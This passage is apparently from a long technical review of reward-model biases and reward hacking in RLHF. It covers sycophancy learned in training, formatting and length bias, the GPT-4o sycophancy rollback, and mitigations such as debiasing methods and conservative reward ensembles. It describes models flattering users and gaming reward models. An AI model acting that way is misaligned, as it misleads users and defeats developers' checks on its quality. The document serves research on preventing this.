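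Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on four-option arithmetic questions and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt also mentioned an option that another person had suggested. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training. Covariances calculated from successive versions of the model added up to within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means the suggestion fully determines the answer.

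This complicates the argument that the danger comes from raters' preferences. Shapira and colleagues reason that optimization can amplify a bias but cannot create one, so the bias must come from the learned reward. In the arithmetic experiment, following a wrong suggestion never earned reward. If the model had adjusted its answers to each prompt independently, as the theorem assumes, it would have learned to reject wrong suggestions. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, and copying was presumably an easy way for a weak model to get more answers right. Removing every bias from the labels would therefore not rule out sycophancy. The experiment did not include stronger models, which may gain less from copying.

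The Price equation can only account for changes after they happen, because it needs the probabilities from both versions of the model. Shapira and colleagues' formula can forecast where a training run will end up using the reward alone, but it assumes ideal training.

### A small amount of biased data

Formatting allows a cleaner test of how a bias passes from labels into a reward model, because researchers can add or remove bold text and lists without changing the words. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) first compared pairs of answers identical except for one such feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the one with a list 75.75% of the time, with ties counted as half a win.

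They then took a set of 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs, removed all comparisons containing the feature, and added a small number in which the formatted answer always won. The table shows how often reward models based on Llama 3 8B preferred the formatted version of an otherwise identical answer.

| Biased comparisons added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
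| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The added 0.70% is about 500 comparisons at most. The theorem about mixed pairs helps to explain why so few were enough. Zhang and colleagues had removed the feature from the rest of the data, so these comparisons were the only direct evidence about formatting, and all of them were biased in the same direction. In ordinary data, other comparisons involving lists would dilute the effect. The experiment is therefore most informative about features that are rare in the data, for which a few consistent labels can determine the reward.

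Optimizing against a reward model biased toward bold text and lists made both more common. Best-of-256 sampling raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Training had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues started from a Llama 3 8B model that rarely used bold text and compared ordinary DPO with two methods that keep generating and scoring new answers during training. The table's last column shows the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

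| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO on one batch of answers | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| DPO repeated on new answers | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

The win rate rose along with the formatting, so a developer watching the benchmark would have seen only progress. Some of that progress was probably real, but the benchmark's judge is itself a GPT-4 model, and the adjustment for length doesn't correct for a preference for bold text.

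These runs had no control trained with an unbiased reward model, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the added comparisons. An earlier model, trained by repeated DPO from the same starting point with a reward model that was not deliberately biased, used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any of the deliberately biased runs. This suggests that existing preference data can already contain a strong formatting bias.

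### The GPT-4o rollback

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that raters favor agreement most when they wrote the prompt themselves, because a rater who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that confirms it. Feedback buttons in a chatbot collect judgments from the people who wrote the prompts. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o whose training had included this kind of feedback.

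OpenAI began releasing the update in ChatGPT on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much focus on short-term feedback.

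OpenAI's fuller account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), states that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because the users had responded well.

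OpenAI is more tentative about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that several changes, each beneficial-looking alone, may have contributed in combination. It believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that user feedback likely amplified the shift, because it sometimes favors agreeable answers.

The covariance formula makes this explanation plausible. Under weak optimization, the effect of a combined reward is the weighted sum of the effects of its parts. Flattery can therefore increase because a new signal favors it, because an older signal that discouraged it has lost weight, or both. We can also reasonably infer that the user trial failed as a check because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal, though OpenAI does not put it in these terms. OpenAI did not publish the signal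 weights or the results of a training run without the thumbs ratings, so we cannot tell from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from what users preferred.

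## The case for removing known biases from the reward

A developer who knows that raters favor long or agreeable answers can try to stop the reward from depending on length or agreement. The penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived does this for agreement with false claims, but the developer needs to know which claims are false. Most other methods target features that are easier to measure, especially length.

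Developers can't tell from the raters' choices alone how much of the reward to remove. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, point out that if quality and length always rise together, a reward for quality and a reward for length predict the same choices. In real data the two are only partly correlated, but every method still needs an assumption about what quality is or what the bias looks like. Developers can build that assumption into the training data, the reward model or the finished scores.

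### Changing the training data

RRM (robust reward model) relies on the assumption that an answer's quality depends on the prompt and that unwanted features do not. Good advice about running is a bad answer to a question about tax, but bold text looks the same under either prompt. Liu and colleagues therefore add to each comparison the answers from two others chosen at random. The six answers form 15 pairs, 14 of them new, all under the original prompt. In eight of the new pairs, only one answer is on topic, and it is labeled the better one. The other six, where neither answer is on topic, are labeled ties.

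In the eight decided pairs, half of the winners are answers that raters had originally chosen and half are answers they had rejected, and the same is true of the losers. Bold text may be common among the originally chosen answers, but it now appears as often in losers as in winners, so it no longer predicts the label. The ties push the reward toward giving bold text no credit.

Many of the new pairs are too easy to teach the model anything. Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Even after this filtering, the training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

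With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on hard chat questions rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. When Liu and colleagues used each reward model to label data for DPO, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and the average answer shrank from 2,416 characters to 1,723. The unadjusted win rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, so the main gain was a similar win rate with much shorter answers.

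In another test, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a tenth of the chosen answers before training. They then added the same phrase to some of the candidates for best-of-n sampling. The ordinary reward model was more likely than RRM to pick candidates with the phrase.

RRM offers little protection against sycophancy, because agreement depends on both the prompt and the answer, and an off-topic reply neither agrees nor disagrees with the user. Biases toward features such as length could also survive, because none of the new pairs compares two on-topic answers. A flexible reward model could fit all the new pairs and still favor longer answers whenever both are on topic. The shorter answers after DPO suggest that RRM does reduce length bias in practice, at least partly.

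In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) aim to remove five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They first measured how far models and people differ on each. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature, so both versions carried traces of rewriting. For each feature, people compared 100 such pairs, with three votes per pair.

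Four public reward models disagreed with the majority vote in 39.4% of pairs on average. They disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only 12.6% of the time on lists, which people also liked. Three commercial models used as judges, including GPT-4o, picked the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one answer used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time, which seems too weak a preference to explain so much disagreement. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to reward models exaggerating small patterns in the data. Part of the effect may come from the measure, which counts only which version scores higher, not by how much. When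 two versions differ only in jargon, even a tiny bonus for it decides every comparison.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference label. Fine-tuning on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones lowered the average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5% and left RewardBench scores essentially unchanged. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

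Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before the fine-tuning, the reward models favored lists about as often as people did, and favored sycophancy less often. The losing answer in the new pairs always has the feature, so training on them lowers the reward for it even when that reward is already low. For sycophancy, though, more disagreement with people could be an improvement, since the people may share the bias.

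Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, list the qualities that should count instead of the biases that should not. Their method, CROME, asks a language model which attributes matter for a prompt, such as factuality or relevance. The language model then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them, which produces a pair with a known winner. A rewrite can change other things as well, since a clearer answer may also be longer. CROME therefore repeats the pairs under unrelated prompts and labels them ties. For a score gap of Δ, the loss for a tie is

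−½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is lowest, at 0.69, when the gap is zero and reaches 1.13 when the gap is 2.

Srivastava and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model, RRM and CROME on UltraFeedback. With versions based on Gemma 2 9B that compare two answers directly, the ordinary model scored 81.2% on RewardBench, RRM 82.5% and CROME 87.8%. CROME also did best on 21 of the 23 kinds of change in reWordBench, which alters test examples without changing their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. CROME's training did not target any of these changes. On hard chat questions, CROME did worse than RRM in three of six comparisons.

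In best-of-n selection at n = 4, GPT-4 preferred CROME's chosen answer in 28.0% of cases and RRM's in 14.1%, with the rest tied. At n = 32, it preferred CROME's in 45.5% and RRM's in 22.0%. CROME's ratio of wins to losses was therefore about two to one at both settings, barely growing with stronger selection.

CROME depends on the language model that chooses the attributes and writes the examples. If that model treats a confident tone as part of clarity, the reward model may learn to favor confidence. However, CROME does not seem to need an especially strong language model. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the open model Gemma 3 27B, CROME still scored 85.2% on RewardBench, against 82.5% for RRM.

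### Changing the reward model

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, train two reward models together as a product of experts, which means multiplying their outputs. The main model has 7 billion parameters. The other has 560 million, trains at a higher learning rate and receives text with random noise added, so that it should learn only crude patterns such as length. After training, Shen and colleagues discard the small model and train the policy against the main one.

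The standard form of the technique adds the two models' score gaps inside the ordinary loss. Suppose the small model scores the longer answer 2 points higher and the main model has no preference. The gradient on the main model's score gap then has size 0.12 if the longer answer won and 0.88 if the shorter one won, so the main model learns mostly from comparisons that length alone would get wrong.

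The method removed only part of the length bias. Starting from a policy fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction data, PPO lengthened answers to HH-RLHF prompts by 34% with an ordinary reward model and by 14% with the new one. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.18 to 0.14 for that base model, and from 0.39 to 0.24 for another. In human comparisons, the new policy had a 57.5% win rate against the ordinary PPO policy, counting ties as half a win. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that some length bias may remain.

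The small model may also learn more than length, because its training doesn't single out length. In one test it predicted about 67% of held-out choices, within a point of the main model. In a test set drawn from the same HH data, always picking the longer answer would be right only about 58% of the time. Some of what the small model learned in place of the main model may therefore have been real quality.

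*ODIN* (2024) describes a more explicit separation. One reward model produces two scores, Q for quality and L for length. Their sum has to fit the raters' choices, while an extra term in the loss,

|correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length,

pushes length out of Q and into L. A further term keeps the weights behind the two scores at right angles. The developer then discards L and trains the policy on Q.

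The experiments used about 22,000 human comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. Kendall's rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. GPT-4 generally scored policies trained on Q higher than other policies whose answers had the same average length, and eight college students also preferred them in a separate study. Tuning the reinforcement learning instead worked less well. A heavier KL penalty kept answers short, but mainly by holding the policy near its starting point, so it improved less.

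The length bias can remain even when the correlation is near zero. Raters chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The accuracies reported in *ODIN* imply that the ordinary reward model scored the longer answer higher in about 78% of pairs, and that Q still did so in about 73%. One possible reason is that the correlation pools answers to different prompts. Shifting every score for a prompt by the same amount does not affect comparisons between its answers, so training can cancel the pooled correlation by lowering all the scores for prompts that attract long answers. Within a single prompt, longer answers would still score higher.

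Both ODIN and a fixed penalty per token treat the effect of length on reward as linear. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the shape of this effect. They first train an ordinary reward model without correcting its length bias. They then train a small network to predict the reward from the answer's length alone. Finally, they train the reward model on the ordinary loss plus the absolute correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. They alternate between the two networks, training each for eight steps at a time, so that the estimate keeps up with the changing reward.

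The fitted curve rises almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and sometimes dips, so a fixed penalty per token would be too small for short answers or too large for long ones.

Zhao and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF data and reported accuracy separately for test pairs in which raters chose the longer answer (about 58%) and those in which they chose the shorter one. The table's estimates of how often each reward model chose the longer answer are based on those figures.

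| Reward model | Chose longer, Qwen 2.5 7B | Accuracy, Qwen 2.5 7B | Chose longer, Gemma 2 9B | Accuracy, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 70.1% | 69% | 66.4% |
| Fixed length penalty | 63% | 70.5% | 66% | 67.3% |
| ODIN | 63% | 70.1% | 63% | 67.8% |
| Bias fitting | 57% | 69.8% | 54% | 67.3% |

Bias fitting came closest to the raters' 58% with Qwen and went slightly past it with Gemma. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the model became less accurate where raters had preferred the longer answer and more accurate where they had preferred the shorter one. With Qwen and best-of-8, the length-adjusted win rate was 68.3% for the ordinary reward model, 71.4% for ODIN and 72.6% for bias fitting. With DPO, the rates were 58.6%, 58.9% and 62.2%, in the same order.

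### Correcting the scores after training

Developers who use someone else's reward model can still adjust its output. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias by locally weighted regression, which fits a smooth curve of score against length and gives nearby points the most weight. If g is that curve, the corrected gap between two answers is

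[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] − [g(length of y₁) − g(length of y₂)].

Suppose a 2,000-character answer scores 3.0 and an 800-character answer scores 2.5. If answers of those lengths usually score 2.6 and 1.8, the corrected gap is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the shorter answer ranks higher. The method assumes that true quality is unrelated to length on average. If longer answers really are better, the usual scores include that advantage and the correction removes it.

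The correction needs no new labels or training, and Huang and colleagues used it to process 300,000 scored answers in 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 public reward models, it cut the average absolute rank correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. When combined with a fixed length penalty, it raised RewardBench accuracy by 3.11 points on average, and no model lost more than about a point. Reward models with little length bias changed little.

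Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO. In one run with Llama 3 8B, the length-adjusted win rate was 41.0% with the original scores, 48.4% with a fixed penalty and 50.5% with the regression. The fixed penalty, the simplest correction, therefore achieved most of the gain. It was less reliable elsewhere, because reward models use different scales and a penalty that suits one may be far too weak for another.

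The same regression works for any feature that a program can count. Applying it to the number of Markdown headings, lists and bold phrases raised RewardBench accuracy by 1.86 points on average.

Sycophancy is harder to count, so Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, look for it inside the reward model. They train a linear probe, a single-layer classifier, to recognize sycophantic answers from the reward model's internal activations. The corrected reward is

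r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y),

where s is the probe's output. They chose λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward did across answers to the same prompt.

Papadatos and Freedman trained the probe on about 400 labeled examples. They noticed that using only matters of opinion would teach it to penalize all agreement, including agreement that the earth is round. They added questions with known answers and labeled agreement on these as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

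They asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems. The user claimed to like the poem, claimed to dislike it, or gave no opinion. They measured sycophancy as the difference between how often the feedback became more positive when the user liked the poem and how often it did when the user disliked it. Under best-of-n with the reward model UltraRM, this gap grew as n rose toward 32, but with the penalty it shrank. A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further.

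The evidence is narrow. The probe's training data included feedback on other poems, and the experiments did not measure whether the feedback became less useful. They also used only best-of-n sampling, so they do not show whether a policy trained with reinforcement learning would learn to exploit the probe's errors. Papadatos and Freedman caution that probes can be brittle.

### Biases that nobody has named

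A developer must suspect a feature of biasing the reward before regression, ODIN or probes can help. *ODIN* leaves other kinds of reward hacking to future work, and regression can only correct for features that can be measured.

*HARVE* (2026) describes a way to treat many patterns at once. A typical reward model turns an answer into a long list of internal numbers, and its last layer scores the answer by taking a weighted sum of them. HARVE compares good answers with matched answers that exploit a known weakness, finds the directions in which their internal numbers differ, and removes those directions from the last layer's weights. If w is the list of weights and u is one such direction, scaled to length one, the edited weights are w − (w·u)u. This edit requires no retraining, and movement along u no longer affects the score.

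The accompanying benchmark has 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 patterns, and all eight reward models tested on it failed badly on some patterns. The edit made them more robust than fine-tuning did and preserved their general ability. The analysis also suggests that reward hacking involves several internal directions at once, which would explain why removing one surface feature is not enough. But HARVE needs examples of each pattern, so it automates removing a bias more than finding one.

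*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) comes closer to discovering biases. It adds adversarial samples, answers that exploit a reward model's errors, to the training data, and reports reward models that are harder to hack and better policies after RLHF. But it is hard to know when a high-scoring answer is bad. If the people or AI judges who decide this share the reward model's bias, they may approve answers that training should reject.

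RRM and CROME don't need a list of biases either, and CROME's results on reWordBench are good evidence that such methods can work on features nobody targeted. But each method still limits in advance which features it covers. RRM covers those unrelated to the prompt, and CROME covers whatever its language model leaves out of the definition of quality.

### Removing a correct signal

An unwanted feature often accompanies something useful. For example, a thorough answer tends to be longer than a vague one, and a user may explicitly ask for detail. Zhao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and doubt that the ideal correlation between reward and length is exactly zero. There is a separate dispute over whether a preference for length is an error at all.

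The measured losses are small but real. ODIN lost 0.9 points of accuracy, though this was measured against the raters' own labels, which partly reflect the bias it removed. RRM's 4-point loss on reasoning questions is harder to discount because those questions have objective answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that unwanted features affect mathematics and code less, which would leave the method little to fix there. This would explain why accuracy didn't improve, but it doesn't explain why accuracy fell.

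Counterfactual examples would be less one-sided if the dataset included, for example, both prompts where a list should win and prompts where prose should. The reward model would then have to learn when a feature helps. Someone must still decide which prompts call for a list, and that judgment may carry the original bias.

### Moving to another feature

Once the reward no longer favors length, a policy might produce more bold text or flattery instead. Whether it does depends on how the developer optimizes. Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain padding and, independently, 10% contain needless bold text. The reward model adds the same bonus for each, and the answers are otherwise equally good. Best-of-16 sampling, with ties broken at random, then selects an answer with bold text 56% of the time. If the developer removes the bonus for padding, this rises to 81%, because bold text is then the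 only feature that affects which answer scores highest.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty behaves differently in theory. Its exact solution multiplies the odds of each independent feature separately, so removing the bonus for one feature doesn't change how often the other appears. The shift appears if the developer then lowers the penalty because length is under control, or trains until the policy has moved as far from its starting point as before.

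The policy experiments with RRM, ODIN, bias fitting and the product of experts measured length and overall quality but did not report whether other suspect features became more common. Their main measures could also hide such a shift, because the length-adjusted win rate doesn't correct for the judge's preference for bold text. A policy that replaced padding with bold text could therefore have appeared to improve.

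## The case for distrusting any single reward model

A developer has to know or assume what a bias looks like to remove it. A more general approach assumes only that any reward model fitted to a limited number of comparisons is wrong in places nobody can list in advance. The developer trains several reward models and compares their scores. Where the models disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the policy should receive less reward there.

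Yan, Lou and colleagues argue in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) that even perfect labels leave such errors. Their toy problem has eight prompts and eight possible answers, with one right answer for each prompt. An ideal rater compares the right answer with two others picked at random, so five of the eight answers to each prompt never appear in the data. The reward model trained on these comparisons was far from ideal, and so was the policy trained on it with PPO. They then trained three more reward models from different random seeds and trained the policy to also do well under the least favorable of them. This produced the best possible policy.

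### Three ways to combine scores

Suppose k reward models score the same answer. The mean is

mean = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k) / k.

The worst-case rule uses the lowest score,

worst case = min(r₁, r₂, …, r_k).

The third rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement,

penalized mean = mean − λ · [(r₁ − mean)² + … + (r_k − mean)²] / k,

where the fraction is the variance of the scores and λ sets the size of the penalty.

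Suppose a user asks for the airport closest to Seattle. One answer is plain and correct, and another is long and repetitive. Four of five reward models give no extra credit for the repetition, but the fifth has learned to reward length.

| Answer | Scores from the five models | Mean | Worst case | Penalized mean, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.99 |
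| Repetitive | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 7.0 | 2.20 | 0.80 | −0.69 |

The mean gives the repetitive answer the higher score, and the other two rules give the plain one the higher score. The rules also differ in how much a policy can gain by exploiting an error in one model. If four models give an answer the same score and the policy raises the fifth model's score by g, the mean rises by 0.2g, without limit. The worst case doesn't rise. The penalized mean changes by 0.2g − 0.08g², which is never more than 0.125 and is negative once g exceeds 2.5. None of the rules helps when all five models have the same error.

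### Why the models need a common zero point

Comparisons don't fix the overall level of a reward model's scores, so the fifth model would fit the preference data equally well with 10 subtracted from both of its scores. It would then give the plain answer −8.1 and the repetitive one −3.0. These are the lowest scores for each answer, so the worst-case rule would use them and wrongly pick the repetitive answer. The penalized mean would also pick the repetitive answer, with −1.09 against −8.21 for the plain one.

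The mean avoids this problem because the shift lowers both answers' average scores by the same amount. The median would still pick the plain answer in this example. But if all five models scored at very different levels, the same model would supply the middle score every time, and the other four would have no influence.

Reward models that start from the same language model and train on the same data may give scores at similar levels, but nothing guarantees it. Eisenstein and colleagues reduce the mismatch with an extra loss term that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. A reward model used alone does not need a common level. *BaseReward* (2025) tests the same term on a single reward model for images and text and leaves it out of the default setup.

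### The first test on language models

Coste and colleagues tested all three rules with Gao and colleagues' gold-model design, using open models. A 7-billion-parameter gold model, trained on human preferences, labeled pairs of answers that a 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote to 46,000 instructions. The researchers made one dataset with these labels and another with 25% of them flipped, to imitate the usual disagreement among human raters.

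They then trained five proxy reward models on identical data, including the same wrong labels. The models differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. Most experiments used proxies with 44 million parameters.

In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the worst-case rule and the penalized mean did not overoptimize on either dataset. The plain mean overoptimized when 25% of labels were flipped. All three rules ended with higher gold scores than the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones.

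A percentage gain in a reward score depends on where zero falls on the scale, so win rates are easier to interpret. The table shows how often the gold model scored the ensemble's answer above a single reward model's answer when 25% of the labels were flipped.

| Optimization and proxy size | Mean | Penalized mean |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-12,500, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-12,500, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
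| Best-of-12,500, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Under best-of-n, most of the improvement came from averaging, and the penalty added between 0.4 and 3.6 points. At 44 million parameters, the unpenalized mean was overoptimized but won almost as often as the penalized mean, so overoptimization either did little damage or harmed only a minority of prompts. The penalty helped more under PPO, adding 7 to 8 points.

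With PPO, the two conservative rules alone reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. This is probably because a KL penalty discourages every move away from the starting policy, while the conservative rules mainly discourage moves toward answers on which the reward models disagree.

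Measurements of the disagreement between the five models support this explanation, as a policy trained on their mean seems to move toward answers that some of them overrate. With clean labels, the variance between the models almost tripled while PPO maximized their mean. With flipped labels, the variance started much higher and still grew about 2.5 times. Under the penalized mean, it grew by only about 20%.

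Choosing one good reward model in advance would take less compute than using an ensemble, but validation loss did not predict which models would overoptimize. The model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. The ensembles also remained effective when Coste and colleagues flipped 35% of the labels or trained for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. Ensembles of four models did about as well as ensembles of five in most cases, and noticeably better than ensembles of three.

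The Seattle question comes from their examples. The policy trained with PPO on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub and a popular destination for travelers. The policies trained with the conservative rules avoided the worst of this repetition, but one put the airport 43 miles away and the other about 70 miles east of the city. The real distance is about 14 miles. The conservative rules removed an obvious exploit, but the small policy still produced false claims, and its reward models may not have encoded the correct distance either.

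### Underrating and overrating

Yan and colleagues explain why it is better for a reward model to score an answer too low than too high. A prompt usually has several good answers, so a policy that misses one because of a low score can still find another, whereas scoring a bad answer too high pushes the policy toward it.

They tested this with a Bayesian reward model ensemble, which takes less compute. One language model feeds five scoring heads, and each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single score. The standard deviation is meant to measure the uncertainty in the head's score. A squared-error loss keeps the heads on a similar scale, which also helps with the zero-point problem.

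The researchers trained Llama 3 8B with PPO on either the lowest or the highest of the five scores. Training on the lowest score gave better results on 12 of 16 benchmarks. It improved the policy more slowly at first on some of them, but training on the highest score gradually made the policy worse.

The lowest score alone can be too cautious, so their full method combines two objectives:

λ · (result under the most confident head) + (1 − λ) · (result under the least favorable head).

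Here λ = 1 is ordinary training with one reward, and λ = 0 is pure worst-case training. After 800 steps, average benchmark accuracy was 2.42% higher with λ = 0.4 than with ordinary training, and 2.03% higher with λ = 0.6. These intermediate values did better than pure worst-case training in most early comparisons. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so the result is better evidence that caution preserves existing abilities than that it makes answers more useful.

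Some of the benefit may come from a weaker reward signal. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues replaced all five scores with random numbers. Performance fell most when the policy trained on ordinary random rewards, less when it trained on the lowest of the five, and least when every reward was zero. The lowest of five random numbers varies about a third less than a single one, so the policy has less variation to optimize against. A worst-case rule can therefore help even when the disagreement between models contains no information about quality.

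### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate reward models need about five times as much memory as one. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to share most of the parameters. Let M be the size of the main network, L the size of a scoring layer, and A the size of a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the network without retraining all of it.

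| Ensemble of k reward models | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Fully separate models | k(M + L) |
| Shared network, separate scoring layers | M + kL |
| Shared network, separate adapters and scoring layers | M + kL + kA |

The second design saves the most, but its models can't differ much. If the scoring layers are linear, the mean of their scores equals the score of one layer with averaged weights. Once trained, the ensemble therefore works like a single reward model unless the developer also uses the disagreement between the layers. Adapters let each model process the text slightly differently.

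With three reward models and a Llama 7B policy, all the ensembles improved win rates over a single reward model. Under best-of-n, the adapter ensemble did about as well as fully separate models. It did best under PPO, where the researchers could not fit three separate models in memory. Its lead on MT-Bench, which uses two-turn questions, was small. It scored 4.35 and the ensemble with separate scoring layers scored 4.20, with standard errors of about 0.1.

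Zhang and colleagues also tried a conservative score, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and found it no better than the mean. This seems to conflict with the PPO results of Coste and colleagues, but Zhang and colleagues optimized less heavily. Their largest n was 200, which limits the KL divergence to 4.3, compared with 8.4 in the earlier experiment, and they ran PPO for only about 300 steps. A conservative score may not help until the policy has moved far enough to find answers that some of the models score too highly.

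*WARM* (Ramé et al., 2024) averages the weights of several reward models instead of their scores, producing a single network that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. The argument for using it on corrupted labels is that separate training runs memorize different errors, so averaging should weaken those errors and preserve what the runs have in common. But once the weights are merged, there is no disagreement between models left to penalize. In that respect, weight averaging resembles taking the plain mean of the scores, which overoptimized in the best-of-n test with flipped labels.

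### Uncertainty inside one reward model

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build uncertainty into a single model. They write the reward as a sum over K hidden factors,

r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K.

Each θ measures how strongly a factor is present in the answer, and each Φ measures how much that factor counts in all answers. None of these numbers can be negative. The model learns a probability distribution for each number, and training samples from these distributions. An extra loss term pulls the distributions toward ones that favor values near zero.

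Keeping few factors active is meant to leave the model less room to memorize odd labels or reward incidental features. The reward formula doesn't directly penalize the policy for answers whose reward is uncertain. The method adds little training time. A reward model with 8 billion parameters took 11.86 hours to train instead of 11.70.

Duan and colleagues tested it on label errors by flipping 10% to 40% of the labels in 40,000 comparisons. With 40% flipped, their model did about as well as an ordinary reward model trained with 10–20% flipped. The next table gives the accuracy of two small models, with no added flips and with 25%, on held-out comparisons from the same source and on RewardBench.

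| Base model and added flips | Held-out, ordinary | Held-out, Bayesian | RewardBench, ordinary | RewardBench, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, none | 68.8% | 74.2% | 64.5% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 2B, 25% | 66.0% | 71.8% | 61.1% | 67.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, none | 74.5% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 79.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 25% | 71.2% | 74.6% | 67.5% | 80.6% |

On held-out comparisons, flipping labels lowered the Bayesian model's score by 2.4 to 2.6 points and the ordinary model's by 2.8 to 3.3. Most of the Bayesian model's lead was already there without added flips. It is clearly the better reward model in these tests, but apart from one RewardBench result with Gemma 2, there is little sign that it specifically resists wrong labels. An ordinary ensemble gained less, scoring 69.9% on held-out comparisons with Gemma 2B and no added flips.

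The method also reduced the influence of length, though it doesn't explicitly target it. On the hard questions of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12. But accuracy on those questions rose by only 2.7 points, to about 36%, so the model still scored the wrong answer higher in most cases.

Duan and colleagues then trained two Llama policies with PPO on their reward and tested them on eight benchmarks. They report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points, but the individual scores they print imply average gains of about 7.5 and 0.2 points. Two benchmarks account for most of the larger gain.

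### Limiting extreme scores

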